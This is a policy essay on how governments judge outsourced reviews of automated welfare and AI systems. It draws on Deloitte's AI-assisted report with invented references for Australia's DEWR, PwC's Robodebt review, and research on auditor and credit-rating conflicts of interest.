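An agency that hires a consultancy because it lacks expertise still has to judge the work it receives. In an unusually well-documented case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review an automated welfare system. The review ended in a public dispute over invented references, and the government later released much of the correspondence.

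### Deloitte's review of an automated welfare system

The Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of rules and software for penalising unemployed people, not an evaluation framework. People who miss appointments or stop looking for work collect demerit points and can lose some or all of their benefit. About 641,000 people a month had to meet its requirements in late 2024, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025).

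In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte said it had to check the software's code against legislation and policy, then deliver a statement of assurance and a longer report with options for improvement. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the software's decisions, the business rules behind them or the department's oversight. Programmers had patched the system so often since 2018 that thousands of lines of code duplicated or contradicted one another. The law required an official to make an active decision before certain penalties, but the software imposed them automatically. In September 2024 DEWR decided to stop one type of cancellation, but 45 more people still lost their payments.

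DEWR had already admitted to three errors, which it called IT defects, that affected at least 1,326 people. Deloitte found that two of the three were mistakes in translating the policy into a design, not bugs in the code. The code did what its designers intended, so a tester who compared the software only with its specification would have passed it.

DEWR chose and paid the reviewer of its own system and published the damning result, so reviewers paid by the body they review are not always lenient. But the department had paused several kinds of penalty before the review ended, so it had less to lose from criticism.

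The department still had to judge the scope of Deloitte's review. In *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*, the Antipoverty Centre complains that the review did not properly examine how employment service providers, the outside organisations that deal with jobseekers, apply suspensions. The centre campaigns against the penalties, but Deloitte itself cites an analysis that traced more than 85% of compliance actions to these providers. Officials need to understand the welfare system to notice such a gap, but they don't need to understand software.

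The title "Statement of Assurance" is also misleading. Deloitte says the work was advisory and not done under Australian assurance standards, and it offers no opinion under them. It gives no legal opinion either, although much of the review concerns whether the software follows the law. DEWR still needed its own lawyers to decide which penalties were unlawful.

### Who found the invented references

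Three days before the date on the final report, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including broken links in 11 footnotes, according to emails released by DEWR. The official did not question in the email whether the cited works existed.

Some public bodies have learned of errors in consultants' work from outsiders. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew "instantaneously" that either an AI had made it up or it was "the world's best kept secret". DEWR learned of the problem on 22 August 2025, when a journalist asked about it. The Finance department,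 which oversees the panel of approved consultants, told senators that it too had found out from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

That day, Deloitte assured DEWR that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order has no such paragraphs. The case was a challenge to Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme, so it was an important authority for a report on automated welfare.

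Deloitte's first list of corrections replaced six citations of a non-existent book, most of them to different pages, with citations of a single real book chapter, without page numbers. The chapter may support all six points, but a reader would have to read the whole chapter to check.

Generative AI caused the errors. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use an AI tool to analyse the code. Deloitte staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete the citations, and they missed some of the errors when they reviewed the output. Deloitte told the Finance department that it had informed DEWR of the cause. DEWR replied that Deloitte had never blamed AI when explaining the errors, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded the instalment, which was about 22% of the contract's original value. A Greens senator wanted the full amount refunded.

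The corrected report of September 2025 kept every finding and recommendation. It also recorded the AI use that DEWR had approved, which was for the code. Deloitte's letter listing the changes does not mention adding a disclosure of the AI use that had caused the errors. Karp (2025) reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026. Deloitte's chief executive apologised to DEWR and accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025).

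The main findings are probably sound, because they rest on code, internal documents and interviews, and the department's admissions support several of them. But outsiders cannot see most of that evidence. The footnotes use labels such as MR18 and ED75 to cite interviews and documents that Deloitte keeps on file. Outsiders could check the published references most easily, and those proved unreliable, which is a reason to trust the hidden evidence less.

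### Checks an agency can afford

After the journalist called, DEWR staff checked the references one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review. They found a parliamentary report credited to the wrong committee and authors with the wrong names, and they could not locate several works. They also marked as accurate Deloitte's citation of an article in the *Monash University Law Review*, but Deloitte's corrected statement lists a different journal. The staff had presumably found the article without comparing the details.

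Officials can check references quickly by sampling them. If 14 of a report's 140 references are invented, an official who looks up 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one invented reference. At ten minutes each, the 20 lookups take less than half a day.

Simple arithmetic can also reveal errors. The corrected statement reports 194,670 suspensions over three months and gives the monthly average as 48,667. The correct average is 64,890, and the stated figure appears to be the total divided by four instead of three. The figure for demerit points contains the same mistake. Both errors remained after a review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer.

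It is harder to tell whether a real source supports the claim attached to it. The journalist's query included an objection that Deloitte had cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney for a recommendation that conflicted with his argument. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic" and misguided, since its proposed design would let officials review difficult cases. To settle this, DEWR needed somebody who had read Carney and understood the software. Testing the findings about the code takes even more work, because someone has to trace a sample of the rules through the code again and compare them with the law.

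Firms have published similar errors under their own names. EY Canada removed a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes from its website after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, found invented sources in it, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. One of the invented sources was a McKinsey report. EY said it was reviewing how the study came to be published, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*.

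KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, writes that UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others had denied the report's claims about how they used AI. GPTZero judged only 5 of its 45 citations accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026). GPTZero profits from alarm about invented sources, but the organisations' denials do not depend on its software. If GPTZero's count is right, an editor who checked three citations at random would have had less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding all three accurate.

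These were marketing publications, so they are weaker evidence about paid work for governments. A closer example is a healthcare report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province, which cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The KPMG case still matters for public criteria, because an official drafting rules for AI agents could easily have borrowed one of KPMG's case studies.

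### The Robodebt report that PwC never delivered

Expertise helps little if the agency doesn't want the answer. The Robodebt scheme pursued welfare recipients for debts, many of which they did not owe. It recovered more than A$750 million from over 380,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A royal commission later found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

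On 15 February 2017, the government commissioned PwC to review the Robodebt scheme, a minister later told parliament (Department of Social Services, *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*). Midway through the review, the department running the scheme told PwC that a visual presentation would be enough. PwC never produced a final report, and the scheme continued for several more years.

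PwC still took a fee of A$853,859. Crikey (2023) reports that the firm promised to repay the money after the royal commission drew attention to the payment in 2023, and that it appears to have been fully prepared to deliver the report. If so, the client was mainly responsible for stopping the report. However, the commissioner said that evidence from one of PwC's partners challenged credulity.

A department with excellent engineers could have suppressed PwC's review just as easily. A contract requiring PwC to send its findings to an outside body, such as the national audit office, would have made suppression harder. DEWR did much better in 2025 by publishing Deloitte's report, which allowed an outside reader to discover that a book it cited did not exist.

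### Criteria written by civil servants

British civil servants have written a testing framework without hiring a consultancy to draft it, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government* (2025), a blog post by the government's Central Digital and Data Office. The Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of public-sector staff who test software, held a workshop in March 2025 and published a first version in June. A public log names everyone who contributed.

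That is much faster than BSI's 22-month contract for finance criteria, although that contract also included a trial. The British text, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, has 11 principles, a list of qualities to examine, and suggested tests for each stage of a project. It is fairly specific about evidence. For example, a team might record that its model wrongly rejects 5% of one group and 9% of another. Under the framework, each department decides whether that four-point gap is acceptable.

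The drafters describe the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard". This suits a team that wants to improve its own system, but a procurement officer would have to add thresholds before using it to fail a supplier. Consultancies may still find work applying the framework, since the drafters list external assessors among its users and suggest external audits for some high-risk systems.

The framework directs testers of software that follows fixed rules to verify that every rule is correct and complete. This check might have caught the Australian design flaws in 2018, but only if the tester had compared the rules with the law. A lawyer and a programmer need to make that comparison together, and no general framework can provide those people.

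The blog post doesn't give the framework's cost or the number of departments using it. One reader commented that she would share it with colleagues at the government's central purchasing body, which is encouraging but doesn't show how widely it is used. If 30 people attended a one-day workshop and five then spent half their time on the text for three months, the total would be about 190 working days. At an assumed £400 a day, that staff time would cost £76,000, far below the €599,510 that BSI agreed to pay for its agriculture criteria. Upkeep is less certain, because the framework's authors have other jobs and no contract requires anyone to produce the next version.

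### Advice and frameworks from universities

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs received advice from universities before it had a framework. *Scoping an AI assurance regime*, by Jackson, Dobbie and colleagues, drew on the knowledge of a former senior public servant, a computer scientist, a lawyer and a governance researcher at Victoria University of Wellington and the University of Auckland. They reviewed what the UK, the US, Canada, Estonia, Finland and New South Wales were doing, and found no common approach or established best practice.

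Jackson and colleagues also compared New Zealand's existing rules with what an assurance scheme might need to test. Almost all the rules covered human oversight and ethics, but they were less consistent in covering whether staff had the necessary skills or whether a system's benefits justified its costs. They therefore recommended a single framework, partly because a small department would struggle to navigate so many separate documents.

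They said a department buying an AI product needs somebody to judge its design, but they expected that ability to be hard to build in departments and "in fact within New Zealand". The EU can make sellers prove compliance, but New Zealand is too small to police them in the same way. The slides list questions with first answers, so they replace the early advice a consultancy might give, but not the detailed criteria that would follow.

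In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) went further, developing a framework at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and trying it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The assessor interviews people involved with the system, collects data, code and documents, and grades each topic on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Most topics receive one grade for the process and another for the outcome. For example, one topic is whether a tool fits an agency's work. Its process grade depends on whether the team behind the tool studied how staff do the job now, and its outcome grade is "lagging" if the old way works better than the tool.

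For the housing tool, the researchers interviewed seven people for one to two hours each: three who built and deployed it, one leader and three users. None was an applicant for housing, although the framework lists affected communities among the six groups an assessor should identify and interview. Applicants might have raised problems that the staff had not noticed.

There is still little evidence that the framework works. Two of the researchers applied it themselves, a form of self-review, and the six outside experts judged it after a ten-minute presentation. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a proper test would follow organisations over time and compare results with other approaches. They also cite earlier research showing that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence of usability or effectiveness.

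Universities also have weaknesses as suppliers. The Carnegie Mellon team relied partly on its members' experience to decide what counts as good practice, much as a consultancy would. It has put its materials online for free, but researchers earn more recognition for creating a new framework than for revising an old one. An agency that adopts a university's framework should decide early who will maintain it.

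### Losing expertise or never having it

Critics argue that outsourcing weakens the agency that does it. Analysts learn by doing difficult reviews, so a department that contracts them out pays to train the consultancy's staff instead of its own. Next time, its staff are less able to write the contract or question the result, and the department needs the consultancy more. DEWR's treatment of broken links as a formatting problem fits this account. So does Brookes's report in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* that the review added to doubts about senior officials' ability to deploy technology.

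Neither example proves that outsourcing caused the weakness. A department that has never had enough engineers will both hire more consultants and make more mistakes, so the two would appear together even if consultants did no harm. Deloitte attributed some of the decay in the Australian software to the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget.

Agencies reply that they cannot recruit fast enough. DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 and had the firm's conclusions by June 2025, while the system was still penalising people. A public recruitment round could have taken much of that time before anyone began reviewing the code.

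The speed argument is strong for an urgent review but weaker for a system that needs constant attention. If a specialist costs A$200,000 a year, including overheads, Deloitte's fee would pay for one for 2.2 years. One specialist would not have completed a full review by June, but DEWR's software had been changing since 2018, and someone who compared each change with the law might have prevented some of the damage. A small agency with only two or three AI systems may not have enough work for a specialist, but it could share one with other agencies or borrow staff from a government AI institute.

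DEWR could have detected much of what went wrong in the Deloitte review without scarce AI expertise, by having somebody look up 20 references, recalculate the averages and ask which tasks Deloitte had given to AI. It would need a programmer to verify the findings about the code, but not a team as large as Deloitte's, because repeating a sample of an analysis takes far less work than producing the whole analysis. DEWR hosted the AI tool that Deloitte used on the code, so it could run a similar analysis after the next change to the system if it kept the instructions and had an employee who could use them.

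## What accounting shows about auditors who also consult

Accounting firms sold advice to the companies they audited long before they were asked to assess AI systems. The US Congress first considered limiting such sales in the 1970s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. Since then, lawmakers have tried several ways to control the conflict of interest, and researchers have tried to measure how much harm it does.

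### How auditors became consultants

Shareholders know a company's finances mostly through accounts that its managers prepare, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a reason to overstate it. An audit gives shareholders an outside accountant's opinion on whether the accounts follow the rules. Companies listed on a stock exchange must be audited, but some companies would buy audits even if no law required them, because lenders also want an outside opinion.

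Shareholders usually vote on the auditor, but in the United States before 2002, managers generally picked the firm and negotiated its fee. The auditor therefore had to please the people whose figures it was checking.

An auditor who already knows a company's books can advise on its taxes or install its accounting software more cheaply than an outsider, and may learn things that help the audit. By the 1990s the largest firms earned a great deal from such work. Arthur Andersen's consulting arm grew so big that it split from the auditors in 2000 and became Accenture, but by then Andersen had already built a second consulting business.

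Enron, an energy trading company in Texas, was one of Andersen's largest clients. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years in accounts that Andersen had approved. Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

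Even if Andersen had sold Enron no advice, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose by upsetting the managers. Critics usually point to the $27 million in consulting fees, but one bankruptcy cannot show which fee mattered more, or whether either did.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Before Enron, the American accounting profession largely wrote and policed its own audit rules. The American Institute of CPAs set the standards, and firms reviewed one another's work. Some members of Germany's AI consortium now have a similar dual role, writing the framework and also carrying out assessments.

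The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended this for companies listed in the United States. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for their audits, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, approves its budget.

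The act also restricted what auditors could sell to the companies they audit. The rules the SEC then wrote ban ten categories of service by FindLaw's count, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems, valuing assets and running the client's internal audit. Most of these services would lead auditors to review their own firm's work. The Big Four could still sell the same services to companies they didn't audit.

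Under the same rules, a company's audit committee, a group of its directors, must approve in advance every service the auditor provides, as the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* explains. The partners who run an audit must hand it over after five or seven years, depending on their role. This limits how familiar they become with the people they audit, but the next partner works for the same firm and also wants to keep the client.

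The company still pays its auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley improved the arrangement by moving the choice of auditor from managers to directors who are supposed to be independent of them, but it didn't give the choice to a third party. Researchers later did that for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Whether consulting fees weaken audits

In early 2001, new rules required American companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services, which let researchers compare those fees with the quality of the accounts. The best-known study looked for signs of earnings management, which means adjusting accounts to reach a desired profit.

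Suppose customers owe a company $100 million, and stock market analysts have forecast that the company will make a profit of $20 million. If the managers expect 4% of the debt to go unpaid, they set aside $4 million, and the profit is $19.5 million. If they decide that only 3% will go unpaid, they set aside $3 million, and the profit becomes $20.5 million, although nothing about the customers has changed. The auditor has to decide whether 3% is a reasonable estimate.

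Accruals are accounting entries that record money that has not yet changed hands. Outsiders cannot see why managers chose a particular figure, so researchers estimate what accruals a similar company would normally have and treat the rest as "discretionary". *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that paid their auditors higher fees for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to report earnings that only just met or beat forecasts. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed the opposite pattern.

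MIT Sloan Management Review summarised this as evidence that auditors are more likely to condone earnings management when clients pay large fees for other work. The study found only a correlation, which supports a more cautious claim. A company that is growing fast or buying competitors tends to need more advice, and its accruals are also harder to predict, so some of what looks like manipulation could be a normal effect of growth or acquisitions.

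*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined the "going concern" warning that an auditor has to add to its report when it doubts that a company will survive the next year. Managers hate these warnings, which can frighten off lenders. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more of them should have issued fewer warnings to companies in similar trouble. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the total. They thought that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by keeping quiet.

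*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* reports that auditors of struggling manufacturers were more likely to issue a warning when their audit fees were higher, but that consulting fees made no significant difference.

The two sets of results can be reconciled fairly easily. An auditor who gives no warning about a company that then fails will face legal action within months, and everyone can see that the warning is missing. Accepting 3% instead of 4% is a small favour that an auditor can defend and hardly anyone will notice. The same auditor could therefore issue the warning but still accept the 3%.

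A study can also find no link when one exists. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that the usual measures are too weak to detect an effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 struggling companies, half buy a lot of advice from their auditors. Auditors warn investors about 50 of the 500 that buy little advice and 40 of the 500 that buy a lot. Even if buying advice caused that one-fifth drop in warnings, a researcher would have to report no significant difference, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

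Sample size cannot explain every null result, however. In Norway, tests covering between about 17,000 and 433,000 annual accounts of private companies found no sign that auditors with unusually high fees were more lenient in their reports. The law may also matter, since among smaller American audit firms, dependence on a client's fees was associated with larger unexplained accruals before Sarbanes-Oxley but not afterwards. Tougher rules may have helped these firms resist pressure, although much else changed in American business after 2002.

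On balance, the research gives little reason to think that consulting fees make auditors hide a client's impending collapse, but somewhat more reason to worry that they sway judgments nobody can easily check. Many decisions in AI evaluation are judgments of this kind, such as whether a system's need for protection is high or moderate.

### Auditors who believe their own bias

An experiment can avoid the problem of fast-growing companies by assigning auditors to clients at random. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from a Big Four firm in the United States, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which a company proposed a doubtful way of recording items such as revenue or research costs, and the accounting rules gave no clear answer in any of them. Half the auditors read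 that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in the company.

Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases on average, against 21% for those working for the investor. That is eight extra approvals in every hundred cases, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time. The auditors also had to say what the right figures would be. Those working for the company leaned in its favour here as well, but Moore and colleagues did not count this result as significant. (The statistics they print for it contradict each other, so one is probably a misprint.)

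The eight-point effect is modest, but the pressure that produced it was very weak. No auditor earned a fee from the imaginary company, met its managers or had to defend a decision to them. The participants also had strong reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, they were 29 years old on average, and in a real audit a more senior partner would review their decisions.

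In another experiment, Moore and colleagues tested whether people could set such a bias aside when paid to do so. They put 112 volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, to negotiate the sale of a company. The advisers first gave a public valuation, then a private one that only the researchers would see. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors had settled on. Their private valuations still favoured their own side, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public. The volunteers were not professionals, and $3 is a small incentive.

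Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". If they are right, fines will deter less than a calculation of expected penalties implies, because an assessor who sincerely believes a chatbot deserves to pass will not expect to be fined for passing it.

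Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help either. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that investors cannot work out how much to discount the opinion of an auditor who discloses a conflict, and that disclosure might even make the auditor more biased. They added that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment. A criterion that asks for "appropriate measures" is ambiguous enough for this to happen.

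### Britain's separation of auditors from consultants

Britain tried to change the incentives inside the firms. After several large companies collapsed in the 2010s, the Competition and Markets Authority complained in 2019 that firms that mainly did other work were carrying out the country's biggest audits. It proposed that the Big Four run their audit and consulting businesses separately. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, set out principles for the separation in 2020, and the firms completed it by late 2024. *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), from the auditing think tank CPIA, describes what they did.

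Each firm now has an audit board with a majority of independent members and publishes a separate profit and loss account for auditing. When a tax specialist from the consulting side helps with an audit, the audit side pays a market price. Firms had no formal prices for such help before the change, and they told CPIA that setting prices and deciding which specialists belonged on which side took the most work. Partners' pay should reward good audits, not sales for colleagues. The FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024) says the audit side should receive no fee for introducing business to the rest of the firm and should earn at least 75% of its revenue from audit work.

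The separation is only partial, because auditors and consultants keep the same brand and the partners still belong to one firm. The advantage is that auditors can still call on the specialists they need.

Audit quality at the Big Four has improved. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that in each of the past two years, at least 89% of the audits inspected at each firm needed no more than limited improvements. At BDO, which did not have to separate its businesses, the figure was 50%. The separation cannot be credited with the whole gap, because BDO differs from the Big Four in many ways, and Forvis Mazars, which did not have to separate either, has also improved over five years. All the firms spent more on quality over the same period and adopted new quality management standards.

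CPIA concedes that the effect of separation is hard to isolate. Its evidence comes from conversations with the firms and the independent members of their audit boards, who are unlikely to say the project wasted money. Even so, some board members warned against overstating their influence. Problems can also persist at firms with independent boards. The FRC found weaknesses in how Deloitte and PwC complied with ethical requirements, and reported that EY had taken action over severe deficiencies in how it handled partner rotation.

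The 75% rule could give firms a reason to put AI assurance on the consulting side, where the protections do not apply. Suppose an audit practice earns £400 million, of which £320 million, or 80%, comes from audits. If it started selling £40 million of AI assurance a year and the FRC did not count this as audit work, the share would fall to 73%. CPIA has raised the same question about assurance on sustainability reports, and the FRC may well adjust the ratio.

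### Weaker backing for the inspectors

The British government had promised a law to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator, and planned a reserve power to split the firms completely if partial separation failed. It dropped the bill in January 2026, saying it wanted to reduce burdens on business, audits had improved and parliament was short of time. ICAEW's *Government abandons audit reform bill* reports that the minister still intends to put the FRC on a statutory footing when time allows.

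The Big Four separated their businesses voluntarily, and no law stops them from reversing the separation. Gill points out in *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting* that almost two-fifths of the FRC's funding comes from voluntary payments by the firms and companies it oversees. He fears that steady pressure will erode the FRC's progress once politicians lose interest. Inspection results show no sign of this so far, but the government abandoned the bill less than a year ago.

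In the United States, the audit inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has a firm basis in law, but its budget is shrinking. The SEC approved $362 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52%, according to CFO Dive. It also appointed a new chair and three new board members. The PCAOB's $350 million budget for 2027 is lower still and needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August the PCAOB was planning to close its office representing investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

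The PCAOB (2026) has also softened a standard, effective 15 December, on how firms control the quality of their own audits. The original version would have required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to bring in at least one outsider to oversee their quality control. The PCAOB dropped this requirement in September as part of a package meant to cut costs.

Its supporters can point to audit quality, which improved again in 2025 across a broad range of firms, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*. This could mean that auditors need less oversight than before, or that the oversight worked. The PCAOB also wants its inspectors to spend more of their time on firms' quality control systems, and the FRC is moving the same way in Britain. Both face the choice BSI faced with its cloud catalogue, between checking an organisation's controls and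 checking what it produces, although both will still inspect individual audits.

### Ethics rules for sustainability assurance

A newer set of rules is closer to what AI assessment would need. In January 2025 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants published standards for people who give assurance on companies' sustainability reports, which cover matters such as carbon emissions. The standards apply to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

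This market looks a lot like the one for AI, because accountants compete with engineers, testing companies and environmental consultants, and the criteria are still changing. The board wrote its standards for all these providers. For the assurance that investors and the public are most likely to rely on, it asks for about the same independence as in a financial audit, including limits on selling other services to the client.

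Similar rules for AI would stop a testing company or start-up from selling a vendor the kind of preparation that an accountant could not sell to an audit client. At present, a public buyer has to find out which rules, if any, bind each assessor. However, the board's standards bind engineers only where a regulator adopts the standards or the engineers agree to follow them, and an AI version would have the same gap.

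### Where financial audits differ from AI assessments

Financial auditors work with settled criteria. An independent board writes American accounting rules, and two auditors will agree on how to record most transactions. Moore and colleagues had to choose their five cases carefully to find questions the rules left open. AI assessors face such questions all the time, and their colleagues may have written the criteria. The eight-point gap in the experiment could therefore be larger in AI assessments, though nobody has tested this.

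Investors who lose money after relying on bad accounts can also sue the auditor, and that threat is a large part of DeFond and colleagues' explanation for why auditors keep issuing warnings. A tenant who loses housing benefit because of a faulty chatbot has no contract with the firm that assessed it, and may never learn of the assessment. Financial failures also tend to come to light, because a company that invents its profits eventually runs out of cash, whereas a chatbot can go on misleading Turkish speakers for years.

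The law also creates demand for financial audits. A listed company that dislikes a strict auditor can look for another, but it cannot go without one, so regulators can add independence rules without shrinking the market. A company selling low-risk AI in Germany, however, can skip the assessment. If strict rules doubled the price of an assessment, some vendors would skip it, and public buyers would have less information. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules only to assessments that a law or a tender makes compulsory.

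AI is in one respect easier to check than a set of accounts, because outsiders can question a public chatbot themselves, while an investor cannot recount the stock in a company's warehouse.

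## What credit ratings show about private judgments written into public rules

Unlike financial auditors, credit rating agencies write the criteria they apply, and for decades American regulators built the resulting ratings into their rules. The agencies were therefore both framework author and assessor, and their clients paid them.

### How a rating works and who pays for it

A company can borrow from many investors at once by selling bonds, which promise interest and repayment on a set date. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the company is to keep that promise and how much investors would recover if it didn't. S&P's scale runs from AAA, for the strongest borrowers, to D, for those that have defaulted. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade", and the rest are speculative, or "junk".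 Companies with better ratings can borrow at lower interest.

John Moody started a business in 1909 that sold ratings to investors, according to the Mercatus Center. In the early 1970s the rating agencies began to charge companies that issue bonds. An article from the Cato Institute offers several possible reasons. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the agencies' manuals without buying them. The bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central may have made issuers more willing to pay for proof that they were financially sound. The agencies may also have realised, belatedly, that issuers could hardly do without a rating.

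Anyone can now see a rating for free, which benefits small investors. But the company issuing the bond pays for the rating, and it wants a high one, not necessarily an accurate one. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. On a $200 million bond, that is up to $85,000.

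### How ratings gained legal force

The SEC requires brokerage firms to hold enough liquid assets to pay what they owe. In 1975 it began using credit ratings to decide how much capital a firm needed against the bonds it held. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, and its staff chose S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which already dominated the market (Congressional Research Service (2024)).

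Suppose such a rule requires $2 of capital for every $100 of investment-grade bonds and $15 for every $100 of junk bonds. (These figures are invented.) A brokerage firm with $50 million of bonds rated BB+ needs $7.5 million of capital. If the agency raises the bonds by one notch, to BBB-, the firm needs only $1 million. If the agency relaxes its method and raises hundreds of bonds by a notch, the capital rule becomes weaker for the whole industry, even though the SEC has not changed it.

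Rules for banks, insurers and pension funds came to depend on ratings too. The SEC's staff recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three. The Mercatus Center complains that the SEC neither published criteria for recognition nor explained its refusals. Congress replaced this informal process with registration and oversight in a 2006 act, which the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) put into effect.

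White (2010) argues in *Markets* that regulators had outsourced their judgments to the rating agencies, which virtually guaranteed that any mistakes would have serious consequences. It also became harder to tell whether ratings were any good. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that ratings could move bond markets even if they contained no information about risk, because regulated investors have to act on them.

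A city that makes an AI certificate a condition of its tenders takes a similar step. If the certifier later lowers its pass mark, the city's requirement weakens without the city deciding anything. Citing a dated edition of a standard avoids part of this problem because the text cannot change, but assessors can still interpret it more leniently over time.

### Shopping among honest raters

Clients can obtain inflated ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose each rater independently rates every bond either one notch too high or one notch too low, with equal probability. The client asks for several ratings and publishes only the highest.

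With one rater, the average error is zero. With two, there are four equally likely results: both too high, both too low, and two in which the raters disagree. The client has at least one rating that is too high in three of these, so the average published error is ¾ × (+1) + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. With three raters, the client has at least one rating that is too high in seven of the eight possible results.

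| Raters consulted | Chance the published rating is too high | Chance it is too low | Average error in notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 |

If the client had to publish every rating, investors could average them and the inflation would disappear. The client also gains less from shopping for ratings when the raters use similar methods, because they tend to make similar errors. AI assessors applying criteria such as "appropriate measures" will probably disagree more than assessors applying a numerical threshold, so a vendor has more to gain by asking three of them for an informal view and hiring the most generous.

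Issuers of ordinary American corporate bonds find it hard to shop for ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all such bonds sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this using the company's published accounts. Issuers of more complex securities can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the information an agency would need. An AI vendor can similarly prevent an unwanted assessment by refusing the assessor access to its system and records.

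### What changed when issuers began to pay

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but S&P did not do so until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

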